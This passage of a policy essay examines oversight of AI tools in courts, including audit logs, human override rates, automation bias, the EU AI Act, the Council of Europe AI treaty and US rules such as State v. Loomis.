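Lim and Akdemir argue that transparency in American, British and Australian courts helps the parties contest a decision, whereas in Chinese courts it lets supervisors see what judges are doing. Yibin's record of what court leaders do is transparent to supervisors, but the villagers who are suing learn nothing from it.

A court that wanted outsiders to trust its records could publish a digital fingerprint of its log every evening. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders could not learn anything about the cases from the code, but a later inquiry that obtained the log could use it to confirm that nobody had rewritten the log. The check would not detect anything that was never logged, such as an unrecorded phone call.

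It should also cover changes to the software. When ICE adjusted its risk tool to reduce overrides, someone who counted only the overrides would have thought the tool was improving.

### Challenging the software itself

Lawyers have sometimes been able to challenge a formula rather than a single result. In 2017, a federal judge let teachers in Houston, Texas, pursue a lawsuit over scores from a secret formula that could get them fired, because they had no way to check the calculations. The school district settled and agreed not to fire teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

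The villagers' lawyer would want a working copy of the LLM to test whether the villagers do better when the defendant is a private developer. The government could hand over a less biased copy than the one the court uses, so the lawyer should first check that the copy reproduces the summary the judge read. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so the court would have to save the exact settings along with the text for this check to work.

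Inspecting the model would help little if the body that controls it also wrote the law and chose the judges. Formal separation of these roles is easy to fake, and the best evidence that it is real is probably a dispute, such as a court refusing a new version of the software and keeping its old one.

### What is a human signature worth?

A rule that a human must approve every decision protects people only if that human is free to disagree.

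In some offices, reviewers almost never overrule the software. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), they did so in only 0.58% of cases. This seems to have been partly because they lacked time and feared their supervisors.

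Other reviewers disagree much more often. Judges in Shanghai departed from about 24% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with AI support, though those recommendations reflected the prosecutors' judgment as well as the software's output.

These rates don't show whether the reviewers reduced errors. Suppose software gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in 5% of cases, and a reviewer overrides it in 5% of cases. No errors remain if the reviewer overrides exactly the wrong answers, but if the reviewer picks cases at random, the error rate rises to 9.5%, because nearly all the overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one.

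People who have their own information can judge fairly well when to follow software. A technical fault in a child-protection office in Pennsylvania once caused software to show staff incorrect risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong. They could compare the score with other records and with details from the phone call reporting the family. A judge who has read only the AI's summary of a file has much less to check the summary against.

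Reviewing also gets harder as the software improves. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people come to trust accurate systems and are then less likely to notice when those systems fail. Suppose a Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year spends an extra 20 minutes checking each draft, and 0.5% of the drafts contain a serious mistake. The judge would spend 248 hours a year looking for about four mistakes, and many conscientious people would start to skim.

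A court could measure judges' attention by planting errors in a few drafts, counting how many the judges caught, and correcting the rest before issuing anything. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by sometimes showing them a fake image of a weapon on the X-ray. But a judge who spots a planted wrong date may still sign a draft that wrongly rejects the villagers' claim. To measure courage, researchers would have to compare the careers of judges who rejected the software's advice in cases against the government with the careers of similar colleagues who accepted it.

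### Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act treats software that helps judges interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk, because of its possible bias, errors and opacity. The rules for such software were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, and by October the standards bodies had published only one.

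Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse any output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper, objects that this puts most of the duty on developers, although automation bias also depends on how and where people use a system. The Act also tells organisations to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. But even a well-designed override doesn't ensure that a judge can safely use it.

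Under Article 86, people affected by a high-risk system's output can also demand an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output. A court might reply that the judge decided and the software only assisted, in which case the judge's signature would weaken the right it was supposed to support. European judges may not accept that argument, because the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar one about credit scores in 2023. It held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

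The less obvious weakness is in what counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples.

| Software | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasons | Yes |
| Finds precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Yes |
| Searches a database by keyword | No |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | No |
| Assigns cases by judges' workload and specialisation | No |

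These lines depend on how close the software comes to legal reasoning. That makes sense for preventing mistakes, but a government trying to win a particular case may gain more from choosing the judge than from editing the draft. The Act also exempts some software that detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, which sounds a lot like China's deviation alerts. The exemption doesn't apply if the software influences a completed human assessment without proper human review, so an alert that a judge must answer before ruling probably shouldn't qualify. But the developer is the first to judge whether it does, which the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe as self-assessment, with registration, monitoring and protection against circumvention.

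A treaty from the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, addresses the problem of concentrated power more directly. Countries that join must take measures aimed at preventing the use of AI to undermine judicial independence. They must give affected people enough information to contest a decision and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. They must also have an independent body to oversee compliance.

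The treaty has a large exception for national security, where governments don't have to apply it but must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. A government could try to call the journalist's case a security matter. The treaty also isn't in force. It has 21 signatories by the Council of Europe's count, but only the EU has ratified it. Eunews reported that it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU isn't a member state.

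### American rules

The United States has no single law on AI in courts. Judges may consider COMPAS risk scores when they sentence people (Gentile, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*). In the leading case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court ruled that a score may inform a sentence but not determine it. The court also required a written warning that the company that makes COMPAS keeps its method secret. A judge who gives the score great weight can still comply by listing other reasons for the same sentence.

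Federal agencies have more detailed instructions from the White House budget office, which told them in April 2025 to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, and offer people a human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The instructions come from the president's office, so a president could also withdraw them.

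Older American law may protect people better. ICE detainees won in New York without needing a law about AI, because they could get the agency's data and put it before a judge the agency couldn't dismiss.

### The same rule in different courts

China's rule that the judge must decide and bear responsibility looks a lot like the EU's. It is ahead in one respect, because the EU makes this point only in *Recital 61* in the AI Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duty by itself.

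The important difference is what happens to a judge who disagrees with the software. Suppose an LLM drafts a ruling against the villagers, and the judge thinks they should win. In a country with secure judges, the judge can delete the draft and write a new one, and the government can only appeal. In some Chinese courts, the judge may have to justify rejecting the draft to leaders who influence promotions. Lifelong responsibility for the decision gives that judge a good reason to read the draft carefully, but may also make agreeing with the software the safest choice.

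Judges aren't secure everywhere in Europe, however. Gentile cites Poland's changes since 2015 as one example of governments giving other branches more control over judges. An AI law that relies on a judge's freedom to disagree loses much of its value when a government takes that freedom away, even if the text of the law stays the same.

### Could these demands do more harm than good?

These safeguards could keep useful tools from people who need them. A worker who waits three years for unpaid wages may lose her home before she wins. Gentile describes growing backlogs and longer proceedings in many countries. In Pakistan, an AI assistant helped trial courts resolve 6.3% more cases. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that postponing the rules has only delayed the problem.

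Checking can also use up the time that AI saves. If software cuts the time to draft a document from an hour to five minutes, but a proper check takes 40 minutes, the judge saves 15 minutes rather than 55. Linna and Linna (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* and recommend starting with simple cases, where existing tools already help.

That seems right for a dispute between a furniture maker and a hotel. Many of the safeguards are also cheap, including publishing a list of case numbers and logging changes if the court already runs its cases on a digital platform. Independent testing of a model costs much more, but one test can cover every case that uses the same version.

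If court leaders decide which cases count as simple, they can call the villagers' lawsuit routine. A rule that is harder to manipulate would require the full safeguards whenever the state is a party, including in every prosecution, and allow lighter checks in other cases. This would cover the government's prosecution of the journalist for underpaying her taxes, but not a libel suit against her by a businessman who is friends with the president. Either side should therefore also be able to ask for the full safeguards, and a judge from another court should decide whether to grant them.
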